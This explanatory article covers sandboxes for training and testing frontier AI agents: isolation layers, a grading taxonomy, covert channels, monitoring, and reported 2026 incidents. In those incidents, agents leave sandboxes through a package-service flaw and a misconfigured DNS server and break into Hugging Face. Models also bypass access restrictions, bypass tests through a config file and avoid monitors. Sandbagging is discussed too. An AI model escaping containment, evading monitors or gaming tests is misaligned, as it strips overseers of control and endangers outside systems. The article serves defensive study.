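# Sandboxed development servers for frontier AI, and whether a larger workspace raises the risk of unexpected capabilities

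## What a development sandbox is and what runs in it

A development sandbox is a computing environment that runs an AI model's actions while limiting what those actions can read, change or contact. AI developers train and test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) in sandboxes because these models run commands, edit files, install software and start services, and some of these actions go wrong. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek does this work. The paper treats the models' behaviour as untrustworthy because a model may corrupt a file system, use up a machine's resources or disturb other jobs on the same hardware.

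Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) note in *AI Sandboxes* that researchers also use the word "sandbox" more loosely, for simulators, virtual copies of physical machines and supervised trials. They reserve it for a controlled environment with explicit means of isolation, monitoring, intervention and record-keeping. They distinguish this from a benchmark, which is a fixed task with a scoring rule, though a benchmark can run inside a sandbox. A "regulatory sandbox" is a legal arrangement under which a company tries out a product while an authority supervises.

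### From a model to an agent

A language model by itself turns text into more text. Software splits the input into tokens, units of a few characters each, and the model produces new tokens one at a time until its response is complete. This process is called inference. Each token takes computation, so developers measure a model's work in tokens and often set a token budget, the maximum number it may use on one task.

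A model needs a second piece of software, called a harness, to open files or run programs, because inference alone does neither. The harness reads the model's response, carries out any request it finds there, such as running a command, and sends back the result. A model running in this loop, where it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses the next, is called an agent.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a user's request for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The harness, which runs on the user's computer, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools available to the model, a description of the sandbox's permissions, the name of the current folder and the user's request. It sends the prompt to OpenAI's servers, where the model runs. The model returns a request to print the README file. The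 harness runs that command on the user's computer, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the servers. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message to the user with no further request.

Codex makes each of these requests self-contained, so the model's only record of the task is the text the harness sends. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens for one round of inference, so once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces its history with a shorter version. An agent's memory over a long task therefore depends partly on its harness, and two agents that use the same model can differ a good deal.

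### One coding task in training

Developers train models with much the same loop. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts tasks, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its responses, to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon built for this purpose, in enough detail to trace a single task from start to finish.

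The task consists of a bug report, a copy of a software project at a fixed version, a set of tests, and an image, which packages the operating system and programs the project needs. A program called an agent worker, which runs outside the sandbox, receives the task and requests a sandbox made from that image. It sends the bug report to the model, which runs on graphics processors elsewhere, and the model responds with a command, such as a search for the function mentioned in the report. The worker sends the command over the network to a small program inside the sandbox, which runs it and returns the output. The worker then adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

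When the agent stops, the training software extracts a patch, which is a list of the lines the agent changed. It leaves out test-configuration files because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. The software then applies the patch in a second sandbox made from the same image, where the tests run. Their result becomes the reward, the service deletes both sandboxes, and the reward goes to the part of the system that updates the model.

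So the model and its parameters stay outside the sandbox. In traces that Yan and colleagues sampled, a sandbox spent 74 to 91 percent of its lifetime waiting for the model's next request. Amazon's runs trained a fairly small model, but DeepSeek's system is arranged the same way. Huang and colleagues call the graphics-processor servers trusted and the sandboxes untrusted, and they block network traffic between the two except through one gateway, which carries every command. When people report that an agent "escaped its sandbox", they will usually mean that its commands reached a machine or file outside the permitted set.

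Some harnesses run inside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post about a service that runs agents for customers, describes an earlier design in which the harness, the session record and the sandbox all shared one environment. Code that the model wrote ran next to the access keys. An attacker who planted instructions in a web page or document could expose the keys just by getting the model to read its own environment. Anthropic's engineers then moved the harness out of the sandbox and put the keys where code in the sandbox could not reach them.

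A sandbox also covers only the actions that the harness sends into it. Codex's sandbox applies to the command-line tool that Codex supplies, and Bolin points out that other tools a user connects have to enforce their own limits. An agent can therefore run its commands in a tight sandbox and still have an email tool with no sandbox.

### Three uses in development

RL training uses the most sandboxes. Huang and colleagues divide it into three stages: the model works on a task in a sandbox, software scores the attempt, and the algorithm updates the model's parameters. One unit of DeepSeek's platform, with about 160 machines, runs about 3 million sandboxes a day and up to 380,000 at once. The median sandbox lasts about 15 minutes, but 1% last more than three hours. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks for 122 training runs. Staff could not read that many sessions, so software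 has to detect most problems.

The second use is evaluation before release. In DeepSeek's system, evaluation works nearly the same way as training, except that the developer uses the attempts to measure the model rather than update it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise describes a single service for both, which also supplies environments for generating artificial training data, and stresses that these environments are disposable. Outside bodies test models this way too. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute, presents software for testing agents for dangerous capabilities without putting real systems at risk. The testing program runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, as in training. In some of the institute's tests, the agent's task is to break out of the sandbox.

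An evaluation measures a model together with the environment it runs in, and the environment can change the score even when the work is the same. Yan and colleagues took 500 patches that the makers of a coding benchmark had supplied as correct solutions and graded them under different conditions. Fifteen (3 percent) received different verdicts, eleven of them when the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. An agent that wrote one of those eleven patches in such a sandbox might have scored zero for a correct solution.

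Staff at AI companies also use agents for their own work, a third use that gets less attention in the technical literature. Anthropic's engineers write that they use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, widely across tasks. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a second-hand newsletter account, reports that OpenAI's engineers give Codex repetitive jobs such as renaming, writing tests and sorting through alerts. The developer wants to keep the results of this work, so an agent can do damage to the company's code that somebody has to find and undo, whereas a ruined sandbox in training spoils one attempt. Researchers outside the companies face a small version of the same problem. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) used sandboxes to stop their own coding agents from altering the study's datasets and results.

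### What a workspace contains

A system's workspace is everything it has to work with: time, tokens, processors, memory, storage, tools, connections and other agents. The sandbox supplies some of these, and the harness supplies the rest. Huang and colleagues give a sample request from the training software for a sandbox with 4 processor cores and about 4 GB of memory that is allowed to download Python packages but not JavaScript ones. Amazon's sandboxes usually have 2 virtual processors and 8 GB of memory. Neither specification includes tokens, because the model uses those outside the sandbox.

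The study by Sonthalia and colleagues gives a fuller specification, listing most of the parts in one place, though it describes an academic benchmark rather than an AI company's set-up. Each agent received millions of unlabelled items and had to label them all. In one task, it received 5.62 million documents and had to give its confidence that a machine wrote each one. The budget was far too small to run the model on every item, so the agent had to find another method, such as writing a program or training a small model of its own.

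| Part of the workspace | What each agent had |
|---|---|
| Time | 10 hours |
| Tokens | 5 million, on a weighted count |
| Processors | 8 processor cores and one graphics processor |
| Memory | 64 GB, plus 40 GB on the graphics processor |
| Stored data | the whole set of items in one file |
| Tools | a command line, Python, freely installable packages, and a meter for remaining time and tokens |
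| Connections | the internet, through a proxy |
| Other models | calls to its own model only, at the expense of the token budget |

The weighted count follows the price of different kinds of token:

cost = new input tokens + (cached input tokens ÷ 10) + (2 × output tokens)

Cached input is text that the servers have already processed. The discount matters because a harness sends the whole history again at every step. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens that takes fifty more steps re-sends 5 million tokens of old text, which would use up the entire budget at the full rate but only 500,000 tokens of it at one tenth. "Five million tokens" can therefore describe quite different amounts of work, depending on how they are counted.

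All the agent's internet traffic had to pass through a proxy server, which logged requests and blocked sites that held the answers. Blocked requests returned a message instructing the agent not to try to get around the block. Sonthalia and colleagues acknowledged that their list of sites might have gaps, and they had an AI judge check every run for signs of leaked answers.

An agent can substitute one part of a workspace for another. If it is short of tokens, it can label a few thousand items and use the graphics processor to train a small model on them. Without that processor, it would need far more tokens or a cleverer program. This makes it hard to say how much larger one workspace is than another unless they differ in only one part.

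### Where the idea comes from

Computer security used sandboxes long before AI agents existed. Web browsers run code from unknown sites in them, and analysts open suspected viruses in them to see what the viruses do. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) posed the harder theoretical problem of how a customer can run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure that it doesn't pass the data to the program's owner.

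A confined program could leak data by writing it to a file or sending a message, and an operating system can block those routes fairly easily. But the program could also encode a few bits in the bill for its services, or alternate between heavy and light computing so that another program on the same machine could read a signal in the slowdowns. Lampson called routes of this last kind, which nobody intended for communication, covert channels. His rule that a confined program may not call any other program would stop every leak, but he called it quite impractical, since even reading a file means calling the operating system. The workable alternative is to trust the operating system, list every channel, and block or narrow each one, though Lampson doubted that anyone could prove such a list complete.

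Developers of AI agents are in a similar position. A sandbox is useful only if commands go in and results come out, and most coding tasks need more openings than that. But while Lampson feared the program's author, an AI developer is the author and worries about behaviour that training produced without anyone writing it.

Early writers on AI confinement asked whether people could keep a very intelligent system in a "box". Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that they could not. He compared the system to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Given years, the prisoner could come up with advice that seemed helpful but would also set them free. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a potentially safer design, an "oracle" that only answers questions. Bostrom later recommended confinement as a supplement to giving the system acceptable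 goals. A development sandbox is more open than the nearly sealed box in that debate. It gives the model a command line, a software library and sometimes access to most of the internet, because a model with nothing to interact with could learn and demonstrate very little.

How much to put in is therefore a practical decision, and it can change what a developer sees. In the study by Sonthalia and colleagues, the harness stopped 21 of 60 runs when their tokens ran out, and the researchers repeated those 21 without the cut-off. On spotting machine-written documents, the average score of Anthropic's Opus 5 rose from 0.713 to 0.929, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On a product-search task with a different scale, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol gained only 0.074 and still scored about half as high as when it judged items one by one. Each model had two runs per task, so some of this may be luck. Still,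 anyone who saw only the first result for Opus 5 would have underestimated what it could do.

That task was harmless, and the surprise was a better score. Suppose instead that a developer gives a frontier model more time, tokens or computing power, better tools, a wider network connection, or other agents to work with. Does the system then start to do things its developer did not foresee? If so, is that because it can do more, has access to more, or behaves differently?

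## How developers isolate AI systems

To give an AI system more to work with, a developer usually has to open a network route, a folder, or an account to it. How much that matters depends on what else separates the system from everything outside, which varies greatly between sandboxes. A sandbox may be a virtual computer with no network connection, or an ordinary folder plus a line in the prompt telling the model to stay in it.

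The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a project that appeared in March 2026 and is still under community review, attempts to grade such differences. According to *The AI escape is a red herring*, a TechRadar opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, the taxonomy divides a sandbox into seven layers: separation from the host machine, resource limits, file access, network access, credentials, permitted actions, and logging. Each layer is scored for strength based on what enforces the limit.

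| Strength | What enforces the limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | An agent with the run of the machine |
| 1 | The program's own cooperation | A setting that asks programs to use a proxy, which they can ignore |
| 2 | Software that the program cannot bypass from inside, but that an operator can reconfigure | A firewall outside the sandbox |
| 3 | The kernel, irreversibly once the limit is on | A filter on the requests a program may make to the kernel |
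| 4 | The absence of the thing at risk | A sandbox with no network device |

A second score, from 0 to 3, covers granularity, roughly how finely an operator can set each limit.

### The seven layers

A container is a group of programs with its own files, network settings and list of running programs, so that it can't ordinarily touch anything else on the machine. The kernel, the core of the operating system, provides this separation, and every program depends on it for memory, processor time, files and network traffic. Containers start fast and use little memory, which suits a company that runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once. But all the containers on a machine share the host's kernel, so a flaw in it can expose the host and every other container. Models can escape badly configured containers, and TechRadar's columnist thinks many sandboxes are badly built.

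A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on simulated hardware, so a program that takes over that kernel must still get through the software simulating the hardware to reach the host. Ordinary virtual machines are slow to start, so developers often use stripped-down ones called microVMs and put a container inside each. A flaw in Kata Containers, free software for this arrangement, illustrates the benefit of the extra layer. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the flaw let a user in the container take full control of the microVM, but as far as anyone knows it did not expose the host or the other containers.

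Virtual machines on the same computer still share its processor. In OpenAI's tests, models in separate virtual machines passed made-up secrets to each other through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. One model changed the cache's contents, and the other timed how fast data loaded. This was one of Lampson's covert channels, and no network rule would have blocked it.

Resource limits cap a sandbox's processor time, memory, disk space and running time. They keep a runaway program from using up resources that other programs on the same machine need. They do little against a harmful program that stays within the limits, since copying a password file takes only a few milliseconds. They also don't limit tokens, which the model uses outside the sandbox. If an agent can request more sandboxes, limits on each one don't cap its total use.

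File access rules determine what an agent can read, change or delete. The agent usually works on a copy of a project, so damaging it does little harm. Problems arise when people leave things in the copy that the agent shouldn't see, such as a password in a settings file or a test that contains the expected answers. If somebody later runs the agent's code on another machine, the sandbox's file rules don't protect that machine.

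The network layer matters most to people outside the company. An operator can leave out the network device, block traffic with a firewall, or send all traffic through a proxy that passes only approved requests. Any service the sandbox can reach is a possible way out if it has internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, from an environment that had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) explained that the environment did have a package service with an undiscovered flaw.

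DNS, the system that translates a name such as example.org into a numeric address, is a smaller opening. A sandbox needs DNS to find the sites it may visit, but if the DNS server forwards queries to the outside, each query can carry a short message. A set-up mistake can also connect a sandbox to the internet. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened in tests that the security company Irregular ran on OpenAI's models, even though, according to the instructions, there was no internet access.

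Credentials are the passwords and keys a program uses to access a service. Keeping a key in a proxy outside the sandbox is safer than putting it inside and trusting the agent to use it only as intended. The proxy adds the key to each approved request, so code in the sandbox never holds it. Anthropic's engineers made this kind of change when they moved their harness out of the sandbox. The agent can't copy a key kept in a proxy, but it can still misuse it, because every request the proxy approves carries the key's full permissions. A key that can only download packages is a much smaller risk than one that can also publish them, wherever it is kept.

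An agent can take some harmful actions without escaping its sandbox. If it has permission to edit a company's code, it can delete that code, and if it has a browser, it can submit a form to a real office. The layer for permitted actions therefore restricts specific operations. For example, the harness may block certain commands or require a person's approval before sending an email. Lists of forbidden commands tend to have gaps because a command line offers many ways to do the same thing.

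Logs let people reconstruct what happened, provided that the agent can't alter them, and intervene if somebody notices a problem in time, but logging alone doesn't prevent anything. The TechRadar columnist complains that the taxonomy's logging score covers whether records exist and how hard they are to tamper with, but not how quickly a warning reaches a person. The columnist also complains that the taxonomy has no layer for what follows a failure, such as an automatic shutdown or the replacement of stolen keys.

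### Scoring an invented sandbox

In this hypothetical example, a company trains a coding model in a sandbox with these features. Some details may be debatable.

| Layer | What the sandbox has | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Host separation | A container, with a filter on its requests to the kernel | 3 |
| Resource limits | Caps on processors, memory, disk and time, which the operator can change | 2 |
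| File access | A kernel rule that allows writing only in the project folder | 3 |
| Network access | A firewall that blocks everything except a proxy for approved package sites | 2 |
| Credentials | A key for the package service in the agent's settings, with an instruction to use it only for downloads | 1 |
| Permitted actions | A line in the prompt against deleting the project's history | 1 |
| Logging | A program on the host that records commands and connections, and that the operator can switch off | 2 |

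The sandbox's scores, in order, form its "fingerprint" of 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2. The taxonomy also has rules that link scores to particular threats. Data theft counts as addressed if file access, network access and credentials all score at least 2. This sandbox scores 3, 2 and 1 on these, so data theft does not count as addressed because the credentials score is too low.

Replacing the container with a microVM would raise host separation from 3 to 4, but it would not address this threat, because the agent could read the key just as easily from inside a microVM. If the company instead adds a proxy that keeps the key outside the sandbox, the credentials score rises to 4. When an operator combines several products, the taxonomy takes the highest score at each layer. The three relevant scores are now 3, 2 and 4, and the sandbox passes.

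A passing score does not show that a sandbox is safe. The columnist tried to score OpenAI's July environment from public statements and gave its network layer about 2, which is enough to pass, but that layer did not hold. A microVM earns the maximum of 4 for host separation, yet OpenAI's agents later escaped from microVMs by exploiting a series of bugs, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*. The scores grade the type of enforcement rather than its quality, so a well-built 2 may hold for longer than a faulty 4. The evidence behind the scores is also thin for now. The project has scored 26 products, nearly all from their documentation, although it provides a program for checking the claims on a running sandbox. For OpenAI's environment, the columnist found nothing public on resource limits or file access, and only the words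 "highly isolated" on host separation.

### OpenAI's requirements of August 2026

OpenAI published stricter rules for its research environments in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August 2026. The rules followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack capabilities. They affect most of the seven layers.

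Stronger sandboxes are now required for any job that runs code written by a model. The rule also covers software that only processes a model's output, because a malicious file can take over the program that opens it. A grading program may therefore need a sandbox even if it never runs the agent's code.

OpenAI aims to isolate its networks so that a single break-in, whether into a job or a service that supports it, is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The benefit depends on how independent the barriers are. If an agent had a 1 in 100 chance of getting through each of two unrelated barriers, it would get through both 1 time in 10,000. If both barriers rely on the same faulty program, the chance stays close to 1 in 100. That is presumably why OpenAI also removed potentially vulnerable services that many jobs shared. It cut back standing privileges, which are permissions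 an account holds even when it doesn't need them, and is investing in automated attacks by its own models to test the boundaries continuously.

The strictest version applies to Astra and to all work related to cyberattacks. When the post was published, a significant number of Astra jobs were still waiting for environments that met the standard. OpenAI had also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was on hold. The company describes the cost and delay to its research as great but gives no total.

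OpenAI's monitoring system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computation and examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimates that the whole system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. If models in a training run use 100,000 processor-hours on inference, for example, monitoring takes about 20,000 more. The percentage applies only to inference, not to the computation that updates the model's parameters, and OpenAI notes that it varies substantially from one job to another.

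The company previously focused this monitoring on the internal use and training of its frontier models. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools in training or evaluation, and whenever Astra uses tools for any purpose.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something concerning. For a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity. An agent could therefore continue for an hour after detection even if everyone meets the deadlines. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a more encouraging test, in which OpenAI replayed the records of the July incident through the new system. The system raised an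 alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But the engineers knew that incident well by then, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour to avoid the monitor.

In a live case in September, the monitoring system flagged an agent that had reached the internet within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert soon afterwards. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to Diario TI. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, two outside organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI says it has fixed every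 weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the two organisations have not verified the fixes.

Monitoring also works better on some models than on others. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat while working through a task. Even so, the company says there that it should not rely on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. During training, when it is least sure how a model will behave, it relies on both sandboxes and monitoring.

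### Packages and web pages without the open internet

Most software projects depend on packages, which are ready-made pieces of software downloaded from public collections. An agent without network access can't install them, so it will fail at some tasks it could otherwise do.

A developer can include the expected packages in the sandbox's image in advance, which works until the agent needs a different one. A mirror, which is a copy of a whole package collection on the company's own servers, is more flexible because agents can install anything in it without sending traffic outside. However, the company has to store the copy and keep it up to date, and agents can't install packages that it lacks.

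Many developers use a caching proxy instead of a complete mirror of the public package collection. When an agent requests a package, the proxy fetches it from the public collection and keeps a copy for later requests. A contributor to *OpenAI / Hugging Face incident*, an internet forum discussion, explains that a complete mirror has to include every package an agent might want, while a proxy needs only the ones that agents request. The drawback is that the proxy is itself a program with an internet connection and possible flaws. A forum post is weak authority, but the reasoning fits what happened at OpenAI, where the July agents got out through Artifactory, a third-party package manager that OpenAI ran on its own servers so that its models could install software.

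An allowlist names the destinations that a sandbox may contact and blocks the rest. DeepSeek's sample request, which allows Python packages but not JavaScript ones, is a small allowlist. Approved sites can still pose risks. A site that hosts code may also accept uploads, which would let the agent send data out, and it may hold the solution to the agent's task. A blocklist, like the one Sonthalia and colleagues used, blocks only the sites it names, so the agent can still reach any site missing from it.

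Developers can also use a dated archive, which holds packages or web pages as they stood on a particular day. A test that uses one should run the same way a year later. The archive leaves out anything published after its date, such as the solution to a bug that the agent is supposed to fix. But the model may have learned the solution in training, so a task from before that training may still be too easy.

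OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October 2026, announced that the company trains its frontier models without live internet access. It instead uses an "offline world", a sandbox with stored copies of web pages and simulated services. An agent's searches return results from an index of stored pages, and the pages it opens are copies from OpenAI's own collection, so nothing it does there reaches the real sites. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. These restrictions cover training and most evaluation.

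An AI system can't make a booking on a stored page, and its searches can't find pages that OpenAI did not save. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) mentions simulated online environments alongside the copies, which would make up for some of these limits. Gaps in the collection may also matter for safety. The agent that got out on 20 September through a misconfigured DNS server had a task that involved finding the author of a blog post. It began looking for other routes after its search tool turned up nothing useful.

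In response to that incident, OpenAI blocked the route at two independent layers and restricted DNS queries to approved names and types. It resumed training on 1 October, after its own agents had attacked the environment to look for further weaknesses. It now requires the boundary to hold "even when agents make sustained, sophisticated attempts to breach it", as quoted in EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat*.

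The environment still has some outside connections, which carry measurements, logs and authentication (the checks on who or what is using a system). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the attacking agents found weaknesses in almost all of these services, and that each gave them limited internet access. OpenAI has since repaired software and tightened the network rules. Public records confirm some of those repairs, but only OpenAI has given a full account of how well the whole arrangement works.

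Models trained this way will later work online. OpenAI sells agents that browse the live web and use apps for customers, so a model may learn to browse on stored pages and only later encounter websites that respond to it. An offline environment protects the outside world during training, but it also delays some of what a developer could learn about how the model behaves online.

### Anthropic's limits on internet access

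Anthropic tightened its rules two weeks before OpenAI's post. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases where Claude models had, among other things, submitted a form on a real website and worked around access restrictions. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*, the company extended its restrictions on live internet access across its internal evaluations and will keep them until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It stopped running some public tests and moved others offline.

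These restrictions concern evaluations, whereas OpenAI's policy also covers training. For training, Anthropic said it is instead removing or repairing tasks that reward a model for getting around the limits of its tools. It has also changed its web tools to detect and block potentially unsafe actions. In Anthropic's test, the new detection blocked all the cases in its report, but those cases had prompted the change, so the result is little evidence of how well the tools will handle behaviour that nobody has seen yet.

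### The dispute over full disconnection

After each of these incidents, people asked why the companies did not simply unplug their models. An anonymous security engineer at OpenAI complained on X in September that nearly every one of his posts drew five to ten such comments. According to InfoCom's summary, he answered that training jobs need many different resources and tools, and that thousands of researchers constantly build, change and test the environments. He called sandboxing less simple than it sounds but tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*.

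In an interview with Fortune, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the objection more concrete by describing what an air gap would involve. An air gap physically separates machines from all other networks, with no cable or radio link, so people have to carry data in and out by hand. Researchers normally use distant data centres over the internet. Adler argued that with an air gap, a company would practically have to move its research teams into its data centres, in Iowa or elsewhere. He also doubted that the gain in safety would justify the burden if only one company did this, since its competitors would continue at full speed.

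Others think air gaps are worth the cost. Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, considers true air gaps the real remedy, according to the newsletter Live in the Future (2026). The newsletter describes them as expensive but not impossible.

OpenAI's change of policy partly answers Adler's objection. It shows that a company can take the live internet away from its models without moving its staff to Iowa, because the models can use stored pages while researchers still connect to the machines from elsewhere. OpenAI also did not act entirely alone, since Anthropic had introduced restrictions earlier in the month. But OpenAI accepts much of the objection. TechCentral.ie reports that the company considers complete isolation unfeasible for now because some monitoring and testing requires outside connections.

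Sidhu's argument keeps some force for the same reason. OpenAI's agents found weaknesses in the connections it retained, and an air gap would remove those connections, preventing the kind of failure behind both the July and the September incidents. An air gap would not be perfect either, since the results of training have to leave the building eventually and people make mistakes when they move data by hand. Whether it is worth the drawbacks depends partly on how often the retained connections fail, and a few weeks of operation is not long enough to tell.

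OpenAI had already applied this principle by July 2025, when The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* described a rule that kept internal systems offline unless they had explicit approval. That rule was meant to stop outsiders from stealing the parameters of OpenAI's models. Developers can use much of the same equipment to contain the models themselves, but the barrier then has to hold against a model that is already inside it, with a command line and a task to complete.

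### What an agent can learn from inside

A sandbox can also reveal information about the outside world to an agent that cannot get out. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) placed OpenClaw, a freely available agent, in one of its sandboxes and told it to find out as much as it could about how and why it was there. At first, the agent's only network access was the internal route to the language model it ran on. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute by name, inferred the full name of the employee running it, and put together an accurate timeline of some of the institute's research.

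The agent did this using traces that ordinary computer systems leave in their settings and records. After each round, staff removed or disguised what the agent had used, but it repeatedly found another way to learn the same facts. The experiment involved one agent on one platform, and the agent had been instructed to look. It therefore shows how much a sandbox can reveal, but not how often an agent would investigate its surroundings unasked.

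The institute gives two reasons for concern. The first is that an agent that knows confidential details could leak them, because many of the institute's tests require it to use outside websites and services. The agent could include the details in a request through its own reasoning or because a web page contained planted instructions. The second is that the agent worked out that it was in a sandboxed evaluation, which may make the test results less reliable. A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and might even perform badly on purpose to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging.

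Real computers are full of old files, names and half-finished work, so a sandbox stripped of every identifying detail can suggest to the model that it is being tested. A developer who removes these details to keep secrets from the model may also make the sandbox less like the places where people will use it. Good behaviour in the sandbox would then be weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

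## What "unexpected capability" can mean

A sandbox test shows what an agent did on one occasion with one set of tools, but developers usually want to know what it could have done and what it would do elsewhere.

Suppose a coding agent is asked to fix a bug and, along the way, publishes a package to a public registry. It must have been able to build and upload a working package, and it must have had access to the registry through a key that permits uploads. It must also have used that skill and access to publish, which another model with the same skill and key might never do.

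### Capability, access and propensity

A capability is what a system can do with a stated workspace when it tries. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines it more simply, as the range of tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them. The definition used here includes the workspace because competence varies with it, as Opus 5's score did when Sonthalia and colleagues removed the token cut-off. "When it tries" excludes failures due to refusal or sandbagging.

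Testers can't observe a capability directly and have to infer it from performance. In an example from *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024), a system's score drops when a tester switches to harder mazes, but its maze-solving ability stays the same. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). A single genuine success shows that a system has a capability, but a system that has it may still fail a hundred times because nobody found the right prompt or tool.

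Access means the tools, permissions and connections a system has, which many papers call affordances. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that developers first ask whether a task needs an affordance, then consider every action it would allow and use permissions to rule out the dangerous ones. A download-only key would have stopped the agent in the example.

Propensity is how often a system does something it is able to do. For example, GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, usually refused to write harmful content, but people still obtained it through "jailbreaks", which are prompts designed to defeat a model's refusals. The model therefore had the capability and a propensity not to use it. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and predicts that propensities will be harder to measure than capabilities. One demonstration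 in any setting establishes a capability, but measuring a propensity requires a representative sample of a very large number of settings.

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) places propensities on a scale, including risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on things one knows nothing about). More capability generally helps with a task, but a propensity can be too strong or too weak. For example, an overcautious agent may never finish, and a reckless one may delete the wrong folder. The method therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on the propensity for each task and predicts success for systems that fall between them. Systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because of their propensities.

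A follow-up, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026), adds more traits and uses instructions in the prompt to shift a system along a scale from −3 to +3. A developer who rewrites a harness's standing instructions might therefore change an agent's propensities by accident. But these traits are much broader than a behavior like publishing packages without permission, which a risk-aversion score may not predict at all.

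Capability, access and propensity combine by multiplication:

chance of the act in one run = P(access) × P(attempt, given access) × P(success, given an attempt)

Suppose the agent finds a usable key in 1 run out of 10, tries to publish a package in 1 out of 100 of those runs, and succeeds in half of its attempts. It would then publish a package in 1 run out of 2,000, or 1,500 times a day at 3 million runs a day, the scale of one DeepSeek unit. Removing the key would reduce that to zero, however skilled the agent is.

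A larger workspace can raise all three probabilities. With more hours, an agent may find a key it would otherwise have missed, have more chances to use it, and get further with each attempt. If something surprising happens after a developer enlarges the workspace, the event alone doesn't show which of the three changed.

### What a system can reach

A developer can list the tools it has given an agent, but the agent may be able to get others. To account for this, Sharkey and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research divide capabilities into three classes in their framework.

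| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute capabilities | Everything the system could do if it had any access one cares to imagine | A chatbot in storage that no computer is running can still hold a conversation in this sense |
| Contextual capabilities | What the system can do right now, with its present access | A system that knows how to browse the web cannot do so without a connection |
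| Reachable capabilities | What it can do now, plus what it could do after extending its own access | A system that cannot add six-digit numbers, but can browse, could find a calculator online |

In this framework, more access increases a system's contextual and reachable capabilities but leaves its absolute capabilities the same. Sharkey and colleagues imagine a dangerous system that can only exchange messages with researchers through a terminal. Its contextual capabilities are small, but its reachable capabilities are enormous if it can persuade the researchers to give it internet access.

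In July 2026, OpenAI's agents could attack an outside company without persuading anybody, because of a flaw in the package service that nobody had listed. A list of the tools OpenAI had granted them would have suggested that they couldn't. The idea of reachable capabilities is therefore of limited use in practice, because a developer can define the term exactly and still not know which capabilities an agent can reach.

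If a system's absolute capabilities are what it can do with "any access one cares to imagine," then nearly every system can do nearly everything, because that access could include a connection to a much stronger model that does all the work. Specifying the workspace avoids this problem, but capabilities then have to be assessed separately for each workspace.

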